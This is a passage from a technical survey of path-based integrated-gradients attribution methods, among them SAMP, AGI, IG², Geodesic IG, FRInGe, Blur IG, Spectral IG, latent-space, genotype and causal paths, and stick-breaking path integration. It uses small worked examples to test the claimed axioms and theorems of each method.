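moves the features with the largest $\alpha_j$, and credits them. It stops when every feature has arrived. A cap on the length of each move keeps the sum close to the true integral, and a running average of the gradients is meant to prevent the search from getting stuck on poor choices.

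To justify the greedy search, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues model the accumulating credit as Brownian motion, a random walk with independent steps. With many features, this makes the attributions almost independent, so the search can maximise them one by one. The assumption is awkward because the choice of path changes the attributions only when features interact, that is, when one feature's effect on the output depends on the others.

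For the function traced above, starting at the reference and leaving out the running average, SAMP gives two quite different results.

| Path | $A_1$ | $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Guided IG | 1.1 | 0 |
| SAMP, full moves | 0.1 | 1 |
| SAMP, very short moves | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With full moves, the expected gain is 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the search moves $x_1$ first, and $x_2$ then gains 1. The opposite order would have given a more concentrated result, but the search looks only one move ahead. With very short moves, a feature's expected gain shrinks as it approaches its final value while the other's grows. The search therefore alternates between the two features, and the result is the least concentrated in the table. We can't conclude much about images with thousands of pixels from an example with two features, but it shows that the search can fall far short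 of its own objective.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) wanted to avoid choosing a reference. Class probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and the gradient for the predicted class $t$ is minus the sum of the gradients for all the other classes. They conclude that explaining why the model predicted $t$ is equivalent to explaining how it distinguished $t$ from each other class.

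The method, AGI for short, takes an input and a false class $i$ and walks uphill on that class's output $f^i$:

$$d = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f^i(x)\big), \qquad A_j \leftarrow A_j - \frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}(x)\,d_j, \qquad x \leftarrow x + d .$$

The walk stops when the model predicts class $i$ or after a maximum number of steps. AGI repeats the walk for a random sample of false classes and adds the results, which differs from averaging them only in scale. On ImageNet, Pan and colleagues used 20 of the 999 false classes and at most 20 steps for each. The individual maps can differ in informative ways. The map separating a koala from toilet tissue highlighted only the animal, while the one separating it from a polecat also highlighted the tree trunk.

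Black pixels can now receive credit because the walk can change any pixel. The method still has references, which are the points where the walks end, but the user no longer controls them. If a walk reaches the step limit, its endpoint may not belong to the false class.

The sign function has a larger effect. It moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the pixel's gradient. With only two classes, $f^i = 1 - f^t$, so each step credits feature $j$ with $\varepsilon\,|\partial f^t/\partial x_j|$. No attribution can be negative, and a feature's value matters only through the gradients. If a linear score has the coefficients 1.05 and 10 from the earlier investment example, AGI credits the features in the ratio 1.05 to 10, however much money is in each investment. This is the gradient's ranking, which path methods were supposed to correct. It is a reasonable way to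 identify which features would most easily flip the decision, but it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

Pan and colleagues also argue that steepest ascent in the input space corresponds to a straight line, and hence the shortest path, in the network's last hidden layer, but this isn't true in general. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of that layer with respect to the input and $w$ is the class's weight vector, a step along the input gradient $J^\top w$ moves the layer's activations along $JJ^\top w$. This direction usually differs from that of $w$ and changes along the path.

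### IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, also build the path and the reference together, but they use a real example to set the direction. The method takes an input $x$ and a counterfactual example $x^r$, an input from another class. It then changes $x$ so that the network's internal representation $\tilde f$, normally the activations in the last hidden layer, becomes more like that of $x^r$. Each step has a fixed length $\eta$:

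$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_x \big\lVert \tilde f(x) - \tilde f(x^r)\big\rVert .$$

The walk stops after a set number of steps, whether or not the representations match, and IG² uses the endpoint as the reference. To get each feature's attribution, IG² multiplies two gradients, one of the model's output and one of the distance between representations, and sums the products. The method is named for these two gradients.

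Expected Gradients would use $x^r$ itself as the reference and compare the two images pixel by pixel. IG² concentrates on changes that affect the network. When Zhuo and Ge shifted handwritten 1s around the image and explained them against 7s, the highlighted area followed the top left of the digit, where an extra stroke would turn a 1 into a 7.

They also give a small example, $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at (3,3). On the straight line from (0,0), $x_1$ always exceeds $x_2 - 1$, so $x_2$ gets zero attribution. IG² ends at (0,1) and credits both features. But if the output serves as the representation, the walk first lowers $x_1$ from 3 to 2 and then zigzags along the kink where $x_1 = x_2 - 1$. Unless a step lands exactly on the kink, the moving feature has a gradient of 1 at the start of its move. $x_1$ travels three units and $x_2$ two, so the attributions are close to (3, 2) and sum to 5, although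 the output falls by only 3. Smaller steps don't fix this. Completeness can therefore fail on a path that follows a kink, although Zhuo and Ge claim it for paths of any shape. Users of IG² should check that the attributions sum to the change in output.

The result also depends on the counterfactual example, layer and number of steps the user chooses. Zhuo and Ge argue that the endpoint, unlike an adversarial example, stays close to real data. But they adapt their search from adversarial attacks and remove the limit on the size of the change, and nothing in the update keeps the image realistic.

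### Geodesic IG and its theorem

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, go back to fixed endpoints and choose the path by a measure of length. They were responding to a problem they found with IG on a network that separates two crescents of points and whose output is flat except near the boundary between them. IG gave points in the same flat region very different attributions, often with a large positive value for one coordinate and a large negative value for the other.

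In Geodesic IG, the length of a small move is the amount by which it changes the output, so the length of a path is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla F(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)\big|\,dt .$$

A geodesic is a shortest path under this measure. Salek and Enguehard link it to a condition they call No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

Together with ordinary completeness, this means that no attribution can have the opposite sign to the output difference. By their theorem, a path's attributions satisfy the condition if and only if the path is a geodesic. The theorem holds when $F$ is continuously differentiable, its gradient is nonzero along the path except at isolated points, the path is smooth, and a geodesic between the endpoints exists.

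As stated, the theorem is false in both directions, even for linear functions. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, with reference (0,0) and input (2,1), every path gives the attributions (2, −1). Their absolute values sum to 3 but the output rises by 1, so no path satisfies the condition. The straight line is still a geodesic, because the output rises steadily along it and its length is 1, the least possible. For $F = x_1 + x_2$ and the same endpoints, every path gives (2, 1) and satisfies the condition. This includes paths that overshoot the input and come back, which are not shortest.

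The proof uses a different meaning of "geodesic", a path that always runs parallel to the gradient. On such a path $\gamma_i' = \lambda\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, so each feature's attribution changes at the rate $\lambda(\partial F/\partial x_i)^2$. If $\lambda$ keeps its sign, nothing cancels, and this half of the theorem holds. But such a path rarely connects two given points. For $F = x_1 - x_2$, a path from (0,0) parallel to the gradient (1, −1) never reaches (2,1). The converse still fails, since the straight line for $x_1 + x_2$ satisfies the condition without being parallel to the gradient.

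The condition isn't always desirable either. If a model scores loan applicants by income minus debt, debt should get a negative attribution even when the overall score rises. Salek and Enguehard compare cancellation to hidden offsetting transactions in a ledger, but cancellation can also reflect features that really do have opposite effects, as income and debt do here.

The shortest path under this measure is not unique. A move that leaves the output unchanged adds no length, so all paths along which the output never reverses are equally short. For $x_1x_2$ between (0,0) and (1,1), these include every monotone path, and the attributions could be (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the path chosen. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but with two or more features the problem arises almost everywhere.

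In practice they compute something else. For data with few features, they sample points, connect each to its nearest neighbours and look for the cheapest route from reference to input with Dijkstra's algorithm. The cost of a connection is its ordinary length times the size of the gradients along it. This penalises steep regions even where the path runs along a surface of constant output, so it does discriminate between paths, but the theorem isn't about this cost. For images, they start with points $\gamma_k^0$ on the straight line and run an optimiser for a chosen number of steps to reduce

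$$\sum_k \Big(\lVert\gamma_k - \gamma_k^0\rVert + \beta\,\lVert\nabla F(\gamma_k)\rVert\Big).$$

Salek and Enguehard's paper prints a minus sign in front of $\beta$, which would reward steep regions and contradict the paper's stated aim. The ends of the path can drift, so they add a penalty to keep the ends near the reference and the input. They say the theorem holds only approximately for these paths. The paths also take hundreds of times longer to compute than IG's.

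### FRInGe

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the path by the model's predictions instead of its inputs. Its reference is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, rather than an image. The model's prediction for the input moves towards this distribution along the shortest path under Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way to measure distances between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere of radius 1, where the shortest path is an arc of a great circle.

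With two classes and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01), the halfway point of the arc is about (0.82, 0.18), whereas simple averaging would give (0.745, 0.255). The probabilities change more slowly at the confident end of the arc, where a small change counts for more.

FRInGe divides the arc into $T$ waypoints and looks for images whose predictions match them. It starts at the input and repeats two operations:

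1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the mismatch between the current prediction and the next waypoint.
2. Solve $(G + \lambda I)v = g$ and move the image a limited distance along $-v$.

The step accounts for the model's sensitivity through the matrix $G$, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each direction of the input space. The parameter $\lambda$ prevents very large moves where the model hardly responds. The full version adds terms that favour smooth images and smooth changes.

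The number of steps is $T = \lceil D/\sqrt{2\tau}\,\rceil$, where $D$ is the Fisher–Rao distance to the uniform distribution and $\tau$ is the change in prediction that the user allows per step. In the example, $D$ is about 1.37, so $\tau = 0.01$ gives 10 steps. The method stops after $T$ steps even if the prediction is not yet uniform. It then integrates the gradients of the predicted class's score along the images it has visited. Apart from numerical error, completeness holds, but only relative to the last image, as Martino and Tschiatschek make clear. Their variant FRInGe-B needs less computation but merges all classes except the predicted one, losing the distinctions between them.

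A uniform prediction clearly defines "no information", but many images produce one, including adversarially altered photographs. The smoothness terms partly serve to avoid such images. Martino and Tschiatschek found that the full version beat the variants without any smoothing on most of their measures, for all six networks tested. So a good part of the benefit comes from a preference for smooth changes, which is unrelated to Fisher–Rao geometry.

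### Guarantees and built-in answers

All six methods keep the dummy property, because a feature with zero gradient receives no attribution on any path, but none guarantees linearity. For example, Guided IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for $x_1x_2$ and (0.1, 0) for $0.1x_1$, but it gives (1.1, 0) for their sum, where linearity requires (0.6, 0.5). Kapishnikov and colleagues leave linearity for further study.

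Guided IG preserves symmetry because two symmetric features with equal values have equal partial derivatives. The method therefore moves both or neither, and they receive equal attributions. This doesn't contradict the proof that only the straight line preserves symmetry, since that proof concerns one path used for all functions, and Guided IG's path depends on the function. Zhuo and Ge use the same argument for IG², adding that the walk starts from an input with equal values for the two features, so the reference it builds has equal values too.

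The argument is correct but covers only functions that are exactly symmetric. For $x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_1$ with a tiny $\varepsilon$, IG gives the two features nearly equal attributions, while Guided IG gives all of the attribution to $x_1$. The near-symmetric case matters more because features in trained networks are almost never exactly interchangeable. When SAMP moves one feature at a time, it violates symmetry even for $x_1x_2$, because it has to break the tie arbitrarily. Salek and Enguehard's proof of symmetry for Geodesic IG assumes that the starting direction determines the geodesic, but their measure of length does not guarantee this.

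The methods other than IG² largely preserve implementation invariance because they use only the model's outputs and their gradients. For AGI and FRInGe, however, the two networks being compared must agree on the outputs for all classes, not just the one being explained. IG² can violate the property because it uses a hidden layer. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes that unit count ten times as much in the distance between representations, which changes the path. Zhuo and Ge respond by restating the axiom for networks whose representations agree, which is a much weaker guarantee.

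The remaining objection is that each rule favours a certain kind of answer before it is applied to any model. Guided IG treats steep gradients along the path as noise, although a model may really be that sensitive. Salek and Enguehard argue that paths that depend on the model can make its biases more visible, whereas paths that stay close to realistic data may hide them. Martino and Tschiatschek present the target distribution and the grouping of classes as explicit choices that users can change. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the resulting attributions are more accurate.

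For $x_1x_2$, SAMP's Concentration Principle ranks an attribution of (1, 0) or (0, 1) above an even split, so it requires an asymmetric answer for a symmetric function. SAMP's search also resembles the insertion score, a common test that adds pixels to a blank image in order of attribution and gives a higher score when the output rises early. SAMP builds its path by first adding the pixels expected to raise the output most, so a high insertion score partly measures how well the search worked.

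## Paths shaped by the input's structure or the data

The methods above can violate linearity because their paths depend on the model being explained. A path that depends only on the input, the reference or a dataset avoids this problem, and its designer can't tune it to the model's gradients. The designer must decide what the points along the path should look like. Blur IG and Spectral IG introduce coarse structure before detail. Other methods keep the path close to real data, or use knowledge of which features cause which.

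### Blur IG

A single pixel rarely means much on its own, and image networks respond to edges, textures and shapes. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, therefore replaced dimming with blurring. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it. If $L_p(\alpha)$ is the value of pixel $p$ after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$, its attribution is

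$$A_p = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial L_p}\big(L(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{\partial L_p}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial L_p}{\partial\alpha} = \tfrac14 \nabla^2 L_p .$$

The second equation also describes how heat spreads through a plate. The Laplacian $\nabla^2 L_p$ measures how far a pixel lies below the average of its neighbours, so a pixel receives credit only at the blur levels where it differs from its surroundings. This biases the method towards shape. For a photograph of a baboon, IG with a greyscale reference highlighted the pink face, while Blur IG highlighted the outline of the head and limbs.

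Recording the credit at each blur level also shows the scale at which the network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the credit accumulated as the standard deviation of the blur fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, most of it accumulated as the blur fell from 3 to 0, probably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail.

Xu and colleagues argue that an explanation should compare the image only with versions that have lost information and gained none. They borrow a condition from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of smoothing. The condition is that more blur must not make any local maximum brighter or any local minimum darker. Gaussian blur is the only smoothing filter that meets this condition while changing continuously and treating all directions and scales alike. Fading to black creates no new extremes but can make dark spots darker,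 and fading to noise adds specks.

However, the condition applies to the image, not to the network's response to it. Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label the network gave before the path reached the correct class. For lemons on the Blur IG path, the most common one was "ping-pong ball", even though blurring had only removed detail. The gain in realism over IG from a noise image was modest. Over 100 classes, these labels were on average 8.59 links from the correct one in WordNet, a tree of related concepts, compared with 9.17 for IG from noise.

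Blur IG, which Xu and colleagues present as needing no reference, derives one from the input. At the strongest blur, the image is nearly a uniform patch of its own average colour, and the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the original image and for that patch. A black bird on a pale background therefore changes along the path and can receive credit. The path need not be monotone, since a grey pixel beside a bright area can brighten before it settles at its final value.

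### Spectral IG

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also go from coarse to fine, but the image itself determines what counts as coarse. For each colour channel, the difference between input and reference is a matrix $\Delta = x - x'$. Singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row:

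$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of pattern $i$. In photographs, large patterns tend to hold broad areas of light and dark, and small ones hold texture and noise. The straight line introduces all of them at the same rate. Spectral IG gives each pattern a gate $\phi_i$ that opens from 0 to 1:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

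$$\phi_i(\alpha) = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{\alpha - s_i}{\omega},\,0\right),\,1\right), \qquad s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

Gate $i$ starts to open at $s_i$ and is fully open at $s_i + \omega$, where $\omega$ is the overlap parameter. At $\omega = 1$ all the gates open together, which gives the straight line. As $\omega$ approaches 0, the patterns enter abruptly, largest first. The default $\omega$ is 0.4.

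Take a black reference and a 2×2 image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The uniform pattern has singular value 4 and the chequered pattern has singular value 2. With $\omega = 0.4$, the gate for the uniform pattern opens between 0 and 0.4, and the gate for the chequered pattern opens between $0.6 \times (1 - 2/4) = 0.3$ and 0.7.

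| $\alpha$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Bright pixels | Dark pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The dark pixels overshoot to 1.75 before falling back to 1, so a dark pixel can get a negative score even when brightening it never lowers the output. Suppose the output is the product of the two pixels in the top row, which rises from 0 to 3. IG gives each pixel 1.5, while Spectral IG gives the bright pixel 3.375 and the dark one −0.375. This violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair Friedman's theorem. The negative score makes sense as a comparison with the coarse image, because the pixel is darker than it was there and that darkening lowered the output. But a user who chose a black reference probably expected a comparison with black.

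In a photograph with a black reference, the largest singular value is often much larger than the others. The gates of all the small patterns then open almost together, from just before 0.6 to just before 1. The default path therefore has roughly two stages, a crude first pattern followed by a nearly straight line to the full image. The stages begin to overlap once $\omega$ exceeds about 0.5, which may be why Kim and colleagues' scores fell in eight of nine combinations of dataset and network when they raised $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.6.

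Because the decomposition doesn't involve the model, Spectral IG keeps linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property. Kim and colleagues also prove a form of symmetry: if rotating or mirroring an image never changes the output, the attribution map rotates or mirrors with the image. This differs from the symmetry axiom for pairs of features, which Spectral IG can violate. For an image with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the largest pattern has rows of about (1.17, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.45). The two top pixels start and end with equal values but change differently in between. If the output is their product and the patterns are added one at a time, largest first, the pixels get about 0.28 and 0.72. The black pixel also rises to 0.45 and returns to zero, so it can now get credit.

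### Paths through a generative model

Paths based on blurring or singular values can include images that don't look real. Another approach is to learn what real data look like and interpolate within that. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder network $g$, which turns the code back into an input. The space of codes is called the latent space.

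Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, used this idea on a network that predicts how cells splice RNA. Some of its inputs, such as the length of an exon (a segment of a gene), can't sensibly be zero. Their main latent path moves in a straight line from the reference's code $z'$ to the input's code $z$ and decodes each point:

$$\gamma(t) = g\big(z' + t(z - z')\big).$$

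They also tried paths that hop between nearest neighbours in the data, in either feature space or latent space.

A straight line between codes can still produce sudden jumps between images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, look for a smoother route using a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training encourages randomly drawn codes to decode to plausible data as well. Their method places points $z_0, \dots, z_T$ on the straight latent line, fixes the two ends and moves the others to reduce

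$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \big\lVert g(z_{k+1}) - g(z_k) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The resulting path approximates a geodesic, the shortest route along the surface of images that the decoder can produce. Its length is the amount the image changes along it, whereas Geodesic IG measures change in the model's output. If the surface is flat, the path becomes Enhanced IG's straight line in latent space. With a linear decoder, both latent-space methods would follow the ordinary straight line between the two decoded endpoints.

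Both depend on the quality of the generative model. Manifold IG's path starts and ends at reconstructions, so its attributions sum to the difference in output between the reconstructions, not between the original images. If the VAE smooths away the texture of a dog's fur, that texture is missing from the whole path and gets no attribution, even if the classifier relies on it. Zaher and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions, but that doesn't help explain a classifier already in use. Where the VAE has learned the data badly, codes between two good images may also decode to unrealistic ones, so the path leaves the data just as the straight line does.

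Zaher and colleagues had a working VAE, but it couldn't reproduce the pure black or white images usually used as references, so they added such images to its training set. The path therefore follows data that include images added only to serve as references. Jha and colleagues compared autoencoders with different designs, training samples and starting values, and found that rank correlations of latent neighbourhood similarity were typically between 0.70 and 0.95. Reasonable autoencoders can thus differ in which data points they place close together, and so produce different paths.

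The reference can also matter more than the path. In Jha and colleagues' splicing study, integrating along a straight line from an all-zero reference identified no significant groups of features, while using the latent line identified 85. With median examples from a comparison class as references, the straight line yielded 621 groups and the other paths yielded similar numbers. Most of the latent line's apparent benefit therefore disappeared with realistic references, though a larger number of significant features doesn't necessarily mean better attributions.

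Kim and colleagues list later methods that build on the same idea. DDPath uses a diffusion model in place of an autoencoder, and MA-GIG combines Guided IG's selection of features with a path near the data.

### Words and genotypes

The lack of realistic intermediate points is most obvious for text, which has no equivalent of a half-dimmed photograph. A language model looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that assigns it a vector called an embedding. IG follows a line from the embedding of a neutral token to the embedding of the actual word, then adds up the credit given to the vector's coordinates. If "cat" had the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" had (0, 1), the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) would match no entry in the table, so no sentence could produce it and the network would never have received it in training.

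Discretised paths use real words as their intermediate points. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) write in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* that Discretized IG, which Sanyal and Ren introduced in 2021, interpolates between embeddings and moves each step to a valid word embedding. They object that it does this for each word separately. The resulting words may together form a sentence nobody would write.

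Jumping from word to word also makes the integral less accurate. For $f(u) = u^2$, a single jump from 0 to 1 with the gradient taken at the end gives a credit of 2, although the output rises by only 1. Smaller steps shrink this error for pixels, but a vocabulary has a limited number of words that fit between two others. Joining the words with straight segments allows smaller steps but brings back the meaningless points between them.

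Spectral IG doesn't solve the problem for text. When Kim and colleagues applied it to matrices of word embeddings, a strict largest-first order scored below IG in three of four settings. The method's scores came close to IG's only at high $\omega$, where the path is nearly straight. The largest patterns in such a matrix don't necessarily capture the main meaning of the sentence.

Niwarthana and colleagues work with genotypes, which have the same gap between valid values. At each genetic variant a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the alternative form, and their Parkinson's disease model has an embedding for each of these values but none for 1.4 copies. They require the whole genotype at each waypoint to belong to a real person:

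1. Link each person in the training cohort to the five people whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants.
2. Pick a healthy person as the reference and find the shortest route through these links to the patient.
3. Join the embeddings of successive people with straight segments, and credit each variant with its gradient times its movement.
4. Repeat with other healthy references and average the results.

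Completeness holds because the segments join into one continuous path. The segments still cross combinations of variants that nobody carries, but the gaps they span are meant to be shorter. On average, patients differed from their nearest neighbour in the cohort at 198 of 1,654 variants and from the reference at 612.

Another rule makes the method less practical. The path may pass only through people who match both the patient and the reference wherever those two agree, so that shared variants get no credit. With the average figures, each intermediate person would have to match them at about 1,042 variants. If no such path exists, the method uses the direct line. Niwarthana and colleagues report an average of 4.1 segments per path, which is surprisingly high under this rule in a study of 217 people.

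Cohort paths don't satisfy implementation invariance, because two networks with identical outputs can use different embeddings. They don't satisfy symmetry either, because one of two equally important variants may change before the other as the path moves through people in the cohort.

### Causal IG

A gene can affect a model's prediction without being one of the features the model uses, if it regulates another gene that is. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, designed a method that credits such upstream causes. The user supplies a graph of which features cause which. A separate model $s_j$ then predicts each feature from its direct causes, and $h_j$ is the remainder that they don't explain. The attribution of feature $i$ is

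$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dh_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha + \sum_{j\,:\,i \to j} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The integral before the sum is the feature's direct effect. The sum covers its effect through the features it causes.

Suppose the model is $F = x_2$ and $x_2$ equals $2x_1$ plus a remainder. With reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG gives attributions of $(0, 3)$ because the model uses only $x_2$. In Causal IG, moving $x_1$ by 1 also moves $x_2$ by 2, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets the remainder, 1.

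The attributions still sum to 3, but the method violates the dummy axiom because it credits $x_1$, which the model ignores. Michiels and colleagues intend this, describing the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and saying that it isn't meant for debugging. As with the conditional Shapley value, this is a drawback for an auditor, but a biologist looking for the regulator behind a response may want this kind of credit, provided the graph is right. Missing or reversed arrows reduced the method's accuracy, while extra arrows did little harm.

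The method divides the credit differently, but it still computes its gradients at points on the ordinary straight line, so it doesn't avoid unrealistic inputs. The formula above also passes credit back by only one causal link. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_2$ causes $x_3$ and the model uses only $x_3$, then $x_1$ gets no credit. An extended version passes credit back two links.

### Whether realistic paths are more faithful

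The argument for staying near the data is that training constrains the model's gradients only there, so attributions along a path that strays from it partly reflect accidents of training. Niwarthana and colleagues' measurements support this concern. Gradients on the straight line were 2.5 times as large on average as on the cohort path, and their variance from step to step was nearly ten times as high. The two paths' rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41. These results show that the choice of path matters for their model, but smoother gradients are not necessarily more faithful.

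The reply is that the model is also defined off the data, and an explanation of the model has to cover that part. Suppose two features are equal in every training example, and one model outputs $x_1$ while another outputs $x_2$. The models agree on all the data. On the path from (0,0) to (1,1), which stays on the data, the attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. These attributions are correct, but they depend on derivatives that describe what would happen if the two features differed, which they never do in training.

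A realistic path therefore solves less of the problem than its advocates suggest. It avoids the model's behaviour far from the data, but it still uses gradients in directions that lead off the data, and training doesn't determine those gradients either. Discarding them would make the two models indistinguishable. Users may also need to know how the model behaves on unusual inputs, especially if it will meet them in use. We think a path near the data is a good choice for explaining how the output varies among ordinary cases, but we don't think it is more faithful in general.

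Spectral IG's claim to optimality rests on a standard theorem that the sum of the $k$ largest patterns is the closest rank-$k$ approximation to $\Delta$ in squared error. The theorem is about reconstructing the image and doesn't involve $F$, so the path introduces a small pattern late even if that pattern decides the prediction. The guarantee also applies only to the strict order, not to the half-open gates of the default setting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that optimal reconstruction doesn't imply faithfulness, which they treat as a question for experiments.

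In one experiment, Niwarthana and colleagues simulated a disease caused by 30 chosen variants, trained networks to predict it and checked how well each method's ranking recovered those variants, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.018 is chance. When the variants interacted, the cohort path scored 0.57 and IG 0.31 with 2,000 simulated people. With 200 people, roughly the size of the real cohort, the scores fell to 0.19 and 0.11. When the variants' effects simply added up, the methods were nearly equal, as expected, at 0.62 and 0.61 with 2,000 people. This is good evidence that a realistic path can help to find the causes of a disease, but weaker evidence that it explains the network faithfully. The network may not have learned to use all 30 variants, and a faithful method should give no credit to those the network ignores.

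## Averaging over random paths

A user who sees no reason to prefer one path can draw many at random, compute the attributions along each and average them. Most of these methods keep a single reference, so the paths differ only in their route. The main argument for these methods is based on the structure of ReLU networks.

### What a single path picks up

Within each linear region of a ReLU network the gradient is constant, so the path integral becomes a sum. If $w^{(j)}$ are the weights in region $j$, and $d_i^{(j)}$ is the distance feature $i$ moves while the path is in that region, then

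$$A_i = \sum_j w_i^{(j)}\, d_i^{(j)} .$$

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, use this sum to argue that one path isn't enough. (Their printed version also divides by the total distance, which would break completeness.) Any one path crosses very few of the vast number of regions in an image network, and another path crosses different regions with different weights.

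The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has only two regions, with weights (1, 0) where $x_1$ is smaller and (0, 1) where $x_2$ is smaller. With reference (0,0) and input (1,3), three paths give the following attributions.

| Path | Movement where $x_1$ is smaller | Movement where $x_2$ is smaller | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $x_1$ by 1, $x_2$ by 3 | none | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | $x_1$ by 1, $x_2$ by 3 | none | (1, 0) |
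| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | $x_2$ by 2 | $x_1$ by 1, $x_2$ by 1 | (0, 1) |

The straight line gives $x_2$ nothing because it never enters the region where $x_2$ matters.

Averaging changes nothing if the features don't interact, because every path then gives the same attributions.

### Stick-breaking Path Integration

Jeon and colleagues' method, Stick-breaking Path Integration (SPI), borrows a standard way of generating random probability distributions. It treats each feature's journey from reference to input as a stick of length 1 and proceeds as follows:

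1. Break off a random fraction of the stick, then a random fraction of what remains, and so on. Each fraction $\beta_k$ comes from a $\mathrm{Beta}(1, \alpha)$ distribution, so piece $k$ has length $\pi_k = \beta_k\prod_{l<k}(1-\beta_l)$.
2. Give each piece a random time between 0 and 1.
3. Move the feature by the length of each piece when its time comes. If $S_i(t)$ is the total length of the pieces up to time $t$, the feature's value is $x_i' + S_i(t)(x_i - x_i')$.
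4. Do this independently for every feature, integrate the gradients along the resulting path, and average over many such paths.

Suppose a feature's pieces have lengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and times 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The feature has covered 30% of its distance by time 0.2, 50% by time 0.4 and all of it by time 0.7. Pieces never have negative length, so the path is monotone.

The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how far the paths stray from the straight line. At time $t$, a feature has covered a fraction $t$ of its distance on average, as on the straight line, with variance $t(1-t)/(\alpha+1)$. A large $\alpha$ produces many tiny pieces, so the paths are nearly straight and the method is close to ordinary IG. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the first piece takes up nearly the whole stick, and each feature covers its distance in one jump at a random time.

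For $x_1x_2$ at (1,1) with reference (0,0), the average attribution is (1/2, 1/2) for every $\alpha$, because the two features are interchangeable. But the spread between paths depends strongly on $\alpha$. The variance of $A_1$ is $a/6 + a^2/12$, where $a = 1/(\alpha+1)$.

| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of the distance covered at $t = 1/2$ | Standard deviation of $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
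| 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

On photographs, Jeon and colleagues found that a high $\alpha$ gave speckled maps like IG's, while a low $\alpha$ gave cleaner maps of the object but left a chequered pattern in the background. They got their best insertion and deletion scores with $\alpha = 10$. Since each pixel changes at its own pace, the images along a path combine pixels at different stages, and at low $\alpha$ they are nearly random mixtures of black pixels and pixels at their final values. So the method averages over more of the network's regions, including many that no photograph would fall in.

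A variant, SPI-P, scores each feature by the probability that its attribution exceeds a threshold $\Theta$, set so that only 5% of the averaged attributions exceed it. To estimate this probability, SPI-P computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the feature's attributions over the sampled paths and assumes that they follow a normal distribution.

This rewards unstable features. With a threshold of 1 and a mean attribution of 0.2, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores almost 0, while one with a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.21. The normal assumption can also be far off. When $\alpha$ is near 0, the attributions of $x_1$ in the example above are 0 on half the paths and 1 on the other half. The true probability of exceeding 0.8 is then 0.5, but the normal formula gives 0.27. SPI-P scores are probabilities, so they don't sum to the output difference either.

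### Random orders and the Shapley value

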